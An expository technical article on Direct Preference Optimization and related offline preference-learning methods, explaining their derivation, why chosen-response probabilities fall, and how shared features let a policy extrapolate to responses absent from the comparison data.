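# The Role of Function Approximation in Offline Contrastive Preference Learning

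## How preference pairs train a policy directly

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt and samples its replies from those probabilities. Developers first train the model to predict text, then usually fine-tune it on examples of good replies (supervised fine-tuning). A further stage often uses comparisons, in which a person or another model reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one as chosen and the other as rejected. Offline contrastive methods train the model on a fixed collection of these pairs, without sampling new responses, by raising the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The best known of these methods is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it by simplifying an older procedure that requires more computation.

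DPO became a standard stage in openly documented training recipes in 2024, including those of Meta's Llama 3 and the Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 3. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) dates the move to large-scale reinforcement learning to DeepSeek R1 in 2025. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Timbers says that nearly all the leading recipes have since dropped DPO. Some open models still use it, and both *Olmo 3* (2025) and the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describe a DPO stage after supervised fine-tuning.

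### From comparisons to a reward

DPO starts from a statistical model of how people compare things, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and the chance that a judge prefers one response to another depends on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

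Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A response whose reward is higher by 1 wins about 73% of comparisons, and one whose reward is higher by 2 wins about 88%. Adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change these percentages, so comparisons can provide information only about the differences between rewards, not their absolute level.

The older procedure is two-stage reinforcement learning from human feedback (two-stage RLHF). Its first stage fits an explicit reward model, a separate network that outputs one score for a prompt and response, by making the observed preferences as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula. The second stage adjusts the language model, which this literature calls the policy and writes $\pi$, so as to maximise

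$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, normally the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses sampled from $\pi$. It equals zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as $\pi$ moves probability onto responses that the reference makes unlikely. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the responses it was fitted on, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

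This maximisation has an exact solution. Define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Rearranging the objective gives $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is largest when the divergence is zero, which happens only if $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. The optimal policy is therefore the reference policy with each probability scaled up or down according to reward. If $\beta$ is 1, a one-point advantage in reward multiplies the odds of a response by about 2.7; if $\beta$ is 0.1, it multiplies them by about 22,000.

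Nobody can evaluate this formula directly for a language model, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words and word fragments), there are around $10^{94}$ sequences of twenty tokens. Two-stage RLHF therefore approaches $\pi^*$ by trial and error.

### The substitution behind DPO

Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula round. Solving it for the reward gives

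$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The first term on the right is the implicit reward of the policy. The second, the intractable one, is the same for every response to a given prompt. Since the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for one prompt, $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. What remains is a preference probability written entirely in terms of policies. DPO puts the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, which gives it the implicit reward $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, and fits it to the labels. With $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the loss is

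$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

A training step on this loss raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The step gives the most weight to pairs that the implicit reward currently ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this weighting.

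The cancellation that makes DPO cheap also removes information. Writing out the two implicit rewards and regrouping their terms shows that the loss depends on the policy only through the ratio $\pi_\theta(y_w)/\pi_\theta(y_l)$, which it compares with the same ratio under the reference. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the data consist of one pair in which A beats B. With $\beta = 1$:

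| Policy | A (chosen) | B (rejected) | C (unseen) | Ratio of A to B | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.67 | 0.69 |
| Policy 1 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 5 | 0.29 |
| Policy 2 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.46 | 5 | 0.29 |
| Policy 3 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 5 | 0.29 |

Policies 1, 2 and 3 have the same loss. Policy 1 raises the probability of A and lowers that of B, as expected. Policy 3 moves almost all the probability from both to C, which no judge looked at. This is excellent if C is the best response and terrible if it is the worst, but the pair contains no evidence either way. The KL term in the original objective would have penalised Policy 3's large shift towards C, but DPO keeps that term only as the reference probabilities of A and B.

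Other offline contrastive methods keep this structure and change the shape of the loss. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, proposed Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), whose squared loss, in the notation of *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024), is

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2,$$

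with $\tau$ in the role of $\beta$. Their worry was overfitting. If one response wins every recorded comparison, DPO keeps rewarding a wider gap without limit, however large $\beta$ is, whereas IPO aims for a gap of fixed size. Policies 1, 2 and 3 would tie under IPO as well.

Two-stage RLHF, by contrast, keeps sampling from the current policy during its second stage, scores each sample with the explicit reward model, and updates the policy with a reinforcement learning algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation). A response like C can therefore turn up in training, receive a score, possibly a mistaken one, and gain or lose probability. The KL penalty also applies to C, because the algorithm estimates the penalty from the current policy's samples. DPO does none of this, which avoids the need for a separate reward network and a great deal of sampling. However, Song, Swamy and colleagues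 (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that offline contrastive methods need data with broader coverage of the possible responses than two-stage RLHF does.

### What a policy can express

The loss does not determine the probability of C, which may instead depend on how the policy stores what it learns. A policy class is the set of all policies that a given architecture can express as its trainable parameters vary.

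The simplest class of policy is tabular, with a separate parameter for every response. For a prompt with four possible responses, it might store four scores, exponentiate them, and divide by the total to get probabilities. It can represent any four positive probabilities that sum to one. Raising the score of one response does not change the other three scores.

A log-linear policy computes the scores from features of the responses, $\pi(y\mid x) \propto \exp(w^\top\phi(x,y))$, where $\phi$ is the vector of features and $w$ contains one trainable weight for each. For example, two features, "polite" and "cites a source", can describe four replies: one is only polite, one only cites a source, one does both and one does neither. Training on a single pair in which the reply that is only polite beats the one with neither feature raises the weight on politeness. This also raises the score of the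 reply with both features, although that reply appears in no pair. Function approximation generalizes in this way because responses in the training pairs share parameters with responses outside them.

The same sharing limits what the policy class can express. The log ratio of "polite" to "neither" equals the politeness weight, as does the log ratio of "both" to "cites only". If judges like politeness on its own but find it irritating next to a citation, no setting of the two weights can represent these preferences. A tabular policy could, but only if its training data included the relevant replies. With a log-linear reference policy, the implicit reward has the same limit because it is also a weighted sum of the features, up to a constant for each prompt.

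Language models are a third kind of policy, neural policies, which replace the weighted sum with a network $f_\theta(x,y)$. In a language model, the network outputs a probability for each possible next token, and the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose the chosen reply is "The meeting is on Monday" and the rejected reply is "The meeting is on Tuesday". The first four words have the same probabilities in both replies and cancel in the DPO loss, so the loss depends only on the probabilities of the last word. But the weights that produce "Monday" and "Tuesday" also produce "Friday", so training on this pair will generally change the probability of "Friday" too. Whether it rises or falls depends on what the network has learned about days and meetings, and there is no list of features from which to predict this.

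The derivation of DPO takes $\pi^*$ to be the best policy because the divergence from $\pi^*$ can be brought to zero, which requires a policy class that contains $\pi^*$. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, point out that this argument in effect assumes a tabular class, one that can express every policy. No language model satisfies this assumption, because a few billion parameters cannot set $10^{94}$ probabilities independently. Rafailov and colleagues prove that for any reward, some policy has an implicit reward that yields the same preferences, but their theorem does not guarantee that a given transformer can represent that policy.

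A restricted policy class does no damage if it contains $\pi^*$, which makes the target realisable. Gopalan and colleagues show that in this case DPO with ideal preference data recovers the same policy as two-stage RLHF. If $\pi^*$ lies outside the class, the model is misspecified and the equivalence can fail.

### Both probabilities fall

In 2024 researchers began to report that chosen responses often become less likely during DPO, although the direction of each training step suggests they should become more likely. Later work usually credits the observation to *Smaug*, a paper by Arka Pal and colleagues. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) documented the effect in *From r to Q*, using Pythia 2.8B, a small open language model, and a dataset of Reddit posts and their summaries. When they ran supervised fine-tuning before DPO, the implicit rewards of chosen and rejected summaries both fell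 while the margin between them grew. Without supervised fine-tuning, the average implicit reward showed little trend and that of the chosen summaries stayed above zero.

Their explanation is a short identity. Averaged over responses sampled from the reference policy, the implicit reward of any policy equals

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi\big).$$

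The right-hand side starts at zero and turns negative as soon as the policy changes. Practitioners often build the reference policy by fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone. If that reference reproduces the distribution of chosen responses, their average implicit reward has to fall. Song and colleagues doubt this premise and think it more realistic that both responses in a pair come from the reference policy. In that case, the identity forces a decline only in the average over both responses. Policy 1 in the table above satisfies it while the probability of the chosen response rises from 0.50 to 0.75. The identity also holds for every policy that differs from its reference, whether it is better or worse, so it makes a fall unsurprising without showing where the lost probability has gone.

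Because probabilities sum to one, a fall in the combined probability of a pair's two responses moves probability to responses outside the pair, as *Rethinking DPO* (2025) notes. Those other responses need not be good. *3D-Properties* (2024) shows that during a DPO run, the likelihood of the chosen responses first rises, then declines along with that of the rejected ones, and the lost probability goes to unseen responses.

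Yet DPO can produce better models. In a summarisation experiment by Rafailov and colleagues (2023), with GPT-4 as judge, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best setting. Further supervised training on the chosen summaries alone did not significantly improve the starting model. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues tracked the falling rewards in a different model, so the two results come from separate runs, but they can be reconciled. Unless responses are very short, the training pairs account for a tiny share of a language model's probability to begin with, and almost everything the trained model writes is an unseen response. If its writing has improved while the chosen responses have become less likely, probability must have moved to good responses that were not in the training data.

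*Direct Preference Optimization* leaves open how a DPO policy generalises out of distribution compared with one trained using an explicit reward model. It reports one early test, in which policies trained on Reddit posts summarised news articles. DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO won 26%. The test varied the prompts, but the problem arises even for a single fixed prompt, because the loss is the same whether the policy moves its probability to the best unseen response or to the worst. Song and colleagues attribute movement towards good unseen responses to function approximation, provided that the data and the features together allow the policy to generalise correctly.

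## Three responses with shared features: finding a best response that was never shown

To support their argument about function approximation, Song and colleagues prove in Proposition 6.1 that DPO can produce a policy that gives the best response positive probability even when the dataset omits it, without making any response in the data more likely than it was under the reference. Their proof uses three responses and two features, so readers can check every step by hand.

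The responses are $y_1$ with features $[1,0]$, $y_2$ with features $[\tfrac12,\tfrac12]$ and $y_3$ with features $[0,1]$. The first feature could represent bluntness and the second warmth, which would put $y_2$ halfway between a blunt reply and a warm one. Every policy is log-linear, with weights $w$. The reference weights are $[1,1]$, so each response has a score of 1 and a probability of 1/3. Judges compare only $y_1$ with $y_2$, and their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. Song and colleagues' general theorems require the data to cover every response a policy might produce. This dataset doesn't include $y_3$, so DPO can learn about it only through the features.

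### A misprint in the reward

The proof gives the true reward as $r^*(y)=[10,1]^\top\phi(y)$, as does the preprint, but these weights are wrong. They make the rewards 10, 5.5 and 1, so the best response is $y_1$, which the judges did see. DPO then learns that $y_1$ beats $y_2$ by 4.5 points, raises the probability of $y_1$ to 0.989 and reduces that of $y_3$ to almost zero. This contradicts the paper's claim that $y_1$ and $y_2$ fall and $y_3$ rises.

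Changing the weights to $[1,10]$ repairs the proof. One working example is enough because the proposition claims only that such a dataset exists. The rewards become 1, 5.5 and 10. The reward of $y_2$ is now 4.5 higher than that of $y_1$, so $y_2$ wins $\sigma(4.5)$, or 98.9%, of their comparisons.

Write $\delta = w - w_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the change in the weights and set $\beta=1$. The implicit reward of a response is then $\delta^\top\phi(y)$ plus a constant. To match the judges, DPO needs

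$$\delta^\top\big(\phi(y_2)-\phi(y_1)\big) = \tfrac12(\delta_2-\delta_1) = 4.5.$$

The data fix the difference $\delta_2-\delta_1$ at 9 and leave the sum $\delta_1+\delta_2$ open. Here the sum doesn't matter. The two features of each response add up to one, so adding the same number to both weights adds it to all three scores, and it cancels when the probabilities are normalised. The gap between $y_3$ and $y_2$ is also $\tfrac12(\delta_2-\delta_1)$, so the 4.5 points learned from the seen pair repeat between $y_2$ and the response that nobody compared. The policy is

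$$\pi = \frac{(1,\; e^{4.5},\; e^{9})}{1+e^{4.5}+e^{9}} \approx (0.0001,\; 0.011,\; 0.989).$$

| Response | Features | In the data? | Reference | After DPO, printed reward [10,1] | After DPO, corrected reward [1,10] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | [1, 0] | yes | 0.333 | 0.989 | 0.0001 |
| $y_2$ | [½, ½] | yes | 0.333 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| $y_3$ | [0, 1] | no | 0.333 | 0.0001 | 0.989 |

With the corrected reward, DPO finds $\pi^*$ exactly. Two-stage RLHF would also find it if its reward model were linear in the same features.

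This calculation assumes enough data to measure the gap. In 1,000 comparisons, $y_1$ should win about 11 times, which gives the estimated gap a standard error of about 0.3. If the estimate is within two standard errors of the true gap, the policy still gives $y_3$ a probability between 0.98 and 0.994. With 50 comparisons, there is a 58% chance that $y_1$ never wins. In that case no finite gap minimizes the DPO loss, so DPO keeps moving probability to $y_3$ for as long as training lasts, though this is still the correct direction.

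### Why the preferred response loses probability

It's no surprise that $y_1$ falls, since it lost nearly every comparison. But $y_2$ won nearly every comparison and fell from 0.333 to 0.011. The size of the gap is not responsible. Let the learned gap, divided by $\beta$, be any number $g$. The scores of the three responses, measured from that of $y_2$, are $-g$, 0 and $g$, and so

$$\pi(y_2)=\frac{1}{e^{-g}+1+e^{g}}.$$

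The sum $e^{-g}+e^{g}$ equals 2 when $g=0$ and exceeds 2 for every other value of $g$. The probability of the middle response therefore starts at 1/3 and can only fall.

| Learned gap $g$ | $y_1$ (rejected) | $y_2$ (chosen) | $y_3$ (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.186 | 0.307 | 0.507 |
| 1 | 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.665 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.117 | 0.867 |
| 4.5 | 0.0001 | 0.011 | 0.989 |

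The table, read from top to bottom, also describes the course of a training run, because gradient descent widens the gap gradually from zero. The chosen response loses little early in training. Most of what $y_3$ gains at first comes from $y_1$, and it takes heavily from $y_2$ only later.

This result depends on the uniform reference. If the reference favoured bluntness and gave the three responses probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, the chosen response's probability would first rise, reaching 1/3 at a gap of about 0.7, and would fall below its starting value only once the gap passed $\log 4$, about 1.4. With any reference, a response loses probability whenever its $\exp(r/\beta)$ is below $Z$, the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ under the reference in the formula for $\pi^*$. In the corrected example, $y_2$ has $e^{5.5}\approx 245$ and the average is about 7,400, nearly all of it due to $y_3$.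 The best response always gains probability, unless all responses are equally good, because its $\exp(r/\beta)$ is the largest and so exceeds the average.

Both probabilities can therefore fall when the model learns correctly, but their fall is poor evidence that it has. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that accuracy at predicting preferences does not establish that the generated responses have improved either. Here the odds of $y_2$ against $y_1$ rise from 1 to 90, and they would do so however good or bad $y_3$ was.

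### How one comparison moves every response

The three-response example is a special case of a rule for all log-linear policies. Let $\Delta=\phi(y_w)-\phi(y_l)$ be the chosen response's features minus the rejected response's. The DPO loss on the pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta\,\delta^\top\Delta)$. This is the loss for logistic regression, a method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, with feature differences as inputs. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) states this equivalence as a proposition.

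A step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights by

$$\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\,\delta^\top\Delta)\,\Delta.$$

*Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) derives this update and notes that the factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ starts at one half for every pair and shrinks as the policy separates the two responses. The weights always move along $\Delta$. Since the unnormalised log-score of a response is $w^\top\phi(y)$, the step changes the score of *any* response $y$, seen or not, by

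$$\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\,\delta^\top\Delta)\;\phi(y)^\top\big(\phi(y_w)-\phi(y_l)\big).$$

Training raises an unseen response's score if its features point the same way as the difference between the winner's and loser's features, lowers it if they point the opposite way, and leaves it unchanged if they are perpendicular.

In the corrected example, $\Delta=[-\tfrac12,\tfrac12]$. Its dot products with the feature vectors are $-\tfrac12$ for $y_1$, 0 for $y_2$ and $+\tfrac12$ for $y_3$. Training on the comparison that $y_2$ won therefore leaves the score of $y_2$ unchanged, lowers that of $y_1$ and raises that of $y_3$ by the same amount. With $\eta=\beta=1$, the first step changes the weights from $[1,1]$ to $[0.75,1.25]$, which gives $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ probabilities of 0.254, 0.327 and 0.419.

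To first order, a response's log-probability changes in proportion to $(\phi(y)-\bar\phi)^\top\Delta$, where $\bar\phi$ is the average feature vector under the current policy. A response therefore becomes more likely only if its score increases by more than the average. At the start, $\bar\phi$ equals $\phi(y_2)$, so the probability of $y_2$ hardly changes. As $y_3$ gains probability, $\bar\phi$ shifts toward $\phi(y_3)$, the score gain of $y_2$ falls below the average, and $y_2$ becomes less likely.

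With shared features, the product above gives DPO a mechanism to increase the likelihood of a high-reward response that the comparisons leave out, even though no term of the loss includes that response. The mechanism uses no information about whether the unseen response is good. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that DPO has no such mechanism. In a tabular policy, where the feature vectors of different responses are perpendicular, the product is zero for every unseen response, and only normalisation can change the probabilities of those responses.

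### What the comparisons have to span

Correct extrapolation rests on two conditions. The true reward must be linear in the features, $r^*(y)=w^{*\top}\phi(y)$, apart from a constant. And the step from some seen response $y_s$ to the unseen response $y_u$ must be a combination of feature differences that the judges have compared:

$$\phi(y_u)-\phi(y_s)=\sum_i c_i\,\Delta_i \quad\Longrightarrow\quad r^*(y_u)-r^*(y_s)=\sum_i c_i\,\big(w^{*\top}\Delta_i\big).$$

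Each term in brackets on the right is a reward gap that can be learned from enough comparisons. In the corrected example, the only difference has coefficient 1, so the gap carries over unchanged. To recover all of $\pi^*$, the second condition must hold for every unseen response, including the bad ones, because the probabilities of all responses sum to 1.

Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, base their analysis of DPO on the same span. They allow scores that are smooth but non-linear in the parameters, in which case the gradient of the score replaces the features. They observe that if the candidate responses to a prompt are near-duplicates, some directions in parameter space stay unlearnable no matter how many comparisons the judges make.

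Covering the features is a weaker requirement than covering their differences. In the earlier example, replies can be polite, cite a source, or do both, and their features are $[1,0]$, $[0,1]$ and $[1,1]$ respectively. Judges compare the polite reply with the one that cites a source and never see the reply that does both. The two seen feature vectors span the plane, but their difference is $[1,-1]$. The step from the polite reply to the unseen one is $[0,1]$, which is not a multiple of $[1,-1]$. The comparison therefore shows that politeness is worth more than a citation, but not whether either improves a reply.

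Suppose politeness beats a citation by 2 points. Weights of $[3,1]$ fit this, and so do weights of $[-1,-3]$, under which judges dislike both features. With a uniform reference and $\beta=1$:

| True weights | Reward: polite / cites / both | Best policy's probability of "both" | DPO's probability of "both" |
|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1] | 3 / 1 / 4 | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| [−1, −3] | −1 / −3 / −4 | 0.04 | 0.24 |

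The comparisons are the same in both rows, so DPO returns the same policy. Gradient descent moves the weights only along $[1,-1]$, which is perpendicular to $[1,1]$, so the score of the unseen reply never changes. Its probability still falls from 0.33 to 0.24 because the scores of the other replies change and the probabilities must sum to 1. Other weights fit the comparisons equally well and could give this reply any probability between 0 and 1, so the value 0.24 depends on the starting point and the optimiser. One more type of comparison, such as the polite reply against a reply with neither feature, would determine both weights, because its feature difference $[1,0]$ and $[1,-1]$ together span the plane.

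Song and colleagues use a coverage condition based on features alone. It averages $\phi(y)\phi(y)^\top$ over the seen responses to get a matrix $\Sigma_\mu$, and requires $\phi(y)^\top\Sigma_\mu^{-1}\phi(y)$ to stay bounded on average under any policy. If both seen responses appear equally often, this quantity is 10 for $y_3$ in their example and 4 for the reply that is polite and cites a source. A lower value means better coverage, so the condition rates coverage as better in the case where DPO can learn nothing about the unseen reply. Their example avoids this problem because each response's features sum to one, which puts all three responses on a line whose direction is given by the difference between the two seen responses.

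The distinction is older than DPO. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) bounds the error of a linear reward model fitted to comparisons, and its bound uses the average of $\Delta\Delta^\top$ instead of $\Sigma_\mu$. The paper gives an example of two responses with features $[1,1]$ and $[1,0]$. The first feature is the same in both, so comparing them gives no information about its weight, but choosing between them doesn't require that weight.

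Even a direction inside the span can be poorly measured. Suppose the judges had compared $[1,0]$ with $[0.9,0.1]$ and the unseen response was $[0,1]$. The unseen response would be nine times as far from the better of those two as they are from each other, so any error in the estimated gap between them would grow ninefold. With 1,000 comparisons, a standard error of 0.07 on the measured gap becomes 0.63 on the extrapolated one. Zhu and colleagues prove that this kind of weakness can make a policy fail if it simply picks the response with the highest estimated reward. In a linear problem with four responses, such a policy falls short of the best reward by at least 0.1 on average, whatever the number of comparisons. The shortfall of a pessimistic version, which marks down responses that the data cover badly, shrinks towards zero as data accumulate.

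Han and colleagues turn the same consideration into advice on which pairs to label. Under their assumptions, which include a realisable target and comparisons that cover the whole learnable space, DPO's shortfall after $n$ comparisons is at most a constant times

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(I\,\Sigma_D^{\dagger}\big).$$

For a log-linear policy, $\Sigma_D$ is $\beta^2$ times the average of $\Delta\Delta^\top$ over the labelled pairs, $\dagger$ marks a generalised inverse, and $I$ measures how much the features vary among the responses of the best policy. The expression is large when the policy depends on directions in which the compared responses barely differ. In a synthetic test with 12 features, 200 prompts and 16 candidate responses per prompt, choosing pairs to minimise this expression reduced the shortfall by 4–44% relative to one earlier selection method and by 58–61% relative to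 another. Picking pairs from the responses that the reference policy already favours did badly, though these are the natural pairs to collect. The responses in such pairs may not differ in the directions the policy depends on.

### The same comparisons with a terrible third response

The data don't test the assumption that the reward is linear. If judges liked some warmth but would find the entirely warm reply $y_3$ empty flattery worth −100 points, the rewards of the blunt reply $y_1$ and the mixed reply $y_2$ would still be 1 and 5.5. Judges would still prefer $y_2$ in 98.9% of comparisons, DPO would still learn a gap of 4.5, and the final policy would still give $y_3$ a probability of 0.989. Training would therefore lower the average reward from about −31 under the reference policy to about −99.

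Two-stage RLHF with a linear reward model would make the same mistake, because it would learn from the same comparisons to score $y_3$ at 10 points. Correcting the mistake requires a judge who looks at $y_3$, or a reward model whose form can let added warmth stop raising the score past some point.

Extrapolation can also go wrong when the reward is perfectly linear, if a relevant feature and an irrelevant one are correlated in the training pairs. Suppose that judges care only about correctness, but in every training pair the chosen reply is one unit more correct and one unit longer. Then $\Delta=[1,1]$, and every update raises the weight on length as much as the weight on correctness. A long, wrong reply with features $[0,1]$ gains as much score as a short, correct one with features $[1,0]$. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) study such spurious features, including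 verbosity and sycophancy. They argue that models rely on these features because of the distribution of the training pairs, so collecting more pairs from the same distribution does not fix the problem.

That conclusion has limits. If the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with a reward linear in these features, and the differences span both features, logistic regression will return the weight on length to its reference value given enough data. The reliance on length persists only if one of these conditions fails. For example, the differences don't span both features when length and correctness always rise together. Moya and colleagues study a remedy that supplies the missing direction by adding ties, which are pairs of equally good replies that differ only in the spurious feature, and assigning the winner at random. A tie pushes the policy towards giving both replies the same implicit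 reward, and has no effect if the policy already does so. They found that choosing ties by their predicted effect reduced the reliance about as much as choosing them at random, with fewer ties.

### A hundred responses and sixteen features

Song and colleagues followed their proof with a simulation in which both conditions for success hold. The simulation has 100 responses with 16 features each. They drew random feature vectors for 99 of the responses and scaled each vector so that the absolute values of its entries sum to 1. The remaining response has features $[1,0,0,\dots]$. The true reward has a weight of 5 on the first feature and random weights between −2 and 2 on the other 15.

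They generated 10,000 labelled pairs from the first 50 responses only, so the added response never appeared. They checked that the features of those 50 responses span all sixteen dimensions. The stronger requirement, that the differences between those features also span all sixteen, should hold too, since the differences among 50 random vectors almost surely do. The exception would be if the vectors had no negative entries, because they would then all lie on the plane where the entries sum to one. The added response lies on that plane as well, so the differences would still reach it.

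Song and colleagues applied DPO directly to the pairs. They also applied two-stage RLHF, their example of online reinforcement learning, to the same pairs with a uniform reference. They tracked the log-probability of the best response and the average log-probability of a random subset of the preferred responses. Under both methods, the preferred responses became less likely and the unseen best response became more likely.

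The result confirms that the mechanism works with more than three responses, with noisy labels, and with a gap that DPO has to infer by combining many comparisons. The test is favourable, though, because the best response was constructed to be an extreme point. When the absolute values of a response's features sum to 1, its reward cannot exceed the largest absolute weight, which is 5, and only $[1,0,0,\dots]$ reaches that limit. The random vectors spread the same sum over sixteen entries and mostly earn rewards within a point or so of zero. A rough calculation with $\beta=1$ gives the added response about half of the probability under the best policy, so the average probability of the other 99 has to fall. To find the added response, DPO only needs to learn that the first feature is by far the most valuable. The simulation doesn't show how well DPO would choose among many unseen responses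 of similar quality.

Song and colleagues note that extrapolation is not guaranteed when a response in the data has almost the same features as the best one. With a finite sample, a small error could lead DPO to raise the probability of that response instead, but the policy would remain close to optimal because the two responses earn almost the same reward. This is the mildest possible failure, and it occurs when the comparisons span the direction to the unseen response and its reward follows the features. If either condition fails, the policy can earn much less reward than the optimal one, and neither DPO's training loss nor its accuracy on further comparisons of the same kind would show the shortfall.

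## Five hundred unrelated responses: training without shared features

Song and colleagues also ran their simulation without shared features, using 500 responses and a tabular policy. They drew each reward at random from −10 to 10. They then sampled 10,000 pairs from the first 250 responses, labelled them with the Bradley–Terry model and trained with DPO for 5,000 iterations.

Song and colleagues tracked the average probability of the 250 responses that appeared in no pair. It started at about 0.002, or 1/500, and rose. Its maximum possible value was 0.004, at which the unseen responses would hold all the probability. The rewards were random, so any difference in quality between the seen and unseen responses was due to chance, and the training data contained no information about the unseen ones. They conclude that without function approximation, DPO can make poor unseen responses more likely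 instead of the best one.

That conclusion mixes two questions: which policies minimise the DPO loss, and which policy gradient descent finds when it starts from the reference.

### Policies that minimise the loss

Policies with the same DPO loss can give an unseen response very different probabilities, as the example with responses A, B and C showed. Song and colleagues' Proposition 4.1 shows that, because of this, a policy can score very badly on $J(\pi)$, the KL-penalised reward from which DPO is derived, even when its implicit reward is almost perfect on the responses that the reference policy produces.

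Their construction has three responses, and the reference gives $y_3$ a probability of zero. The best policy $\pi^*$ therefore avoids $y_3$ too. Now take a policy whose implicit rewards for $y_1$ and $y_2$, after adding back the constant for the prompt, are both too low by $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$:

$$\pi(y_1)=e^{-\sqrt\varepsilon/\beta}\,\pi^*(y_1),\qquad \pi(y_2)=e^{-\sqrt\varepsilon/\beta}\,\pi^*(y_2),\qquad \pi(y_3)=1-e^{-\sqrt\varepsilon/\beta}.$$

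The mean squared error of the implicit reward under the reference is $\varepsilon$, which can be arbitrarily small. With $\beta=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the policy gives $y_3$ a probability of 9.5%, while the reference gives it zero. The KL divergence therefore contains the infinite term $0.095\log(0.095/0)$, so $J(\pi)=-\infty$. The errors on $y_1$ and $y_2$ are equal, so the reward gap between them is exactly right and the policy minimises the DPO loss on unlimited data. Song and colleagues prove a similar result for IPO and conjecture that it holds for other offline contrastive methods.

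Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, had already published a simpler case. Their reference policy gives three responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the data contain one pair, in which $y_1$ is preferred to $y_2$. The policy (0.1, 0, 0.9) has the lowest possible DPO loss because it never produces $y_2$, whereas PPO would arrive at (1, 0, 0). They prove that every policy two-stage RLHF can find also minimises the DPO loss, but that some policies that minimise the DPO loss cannot be found by two-stage RLHF. The proof constructs a policy for any reward function, so it assumes an unrestricted policy class. Song and colleagues object that the example needs a judge who always prefers $y_1$, which implies an infinite reward gap. Proposition 4.1 works with bounded rewards. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human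 Feedback*, argue informally that DPO needs infinite data covering every prompt and response to converge to the best policy.

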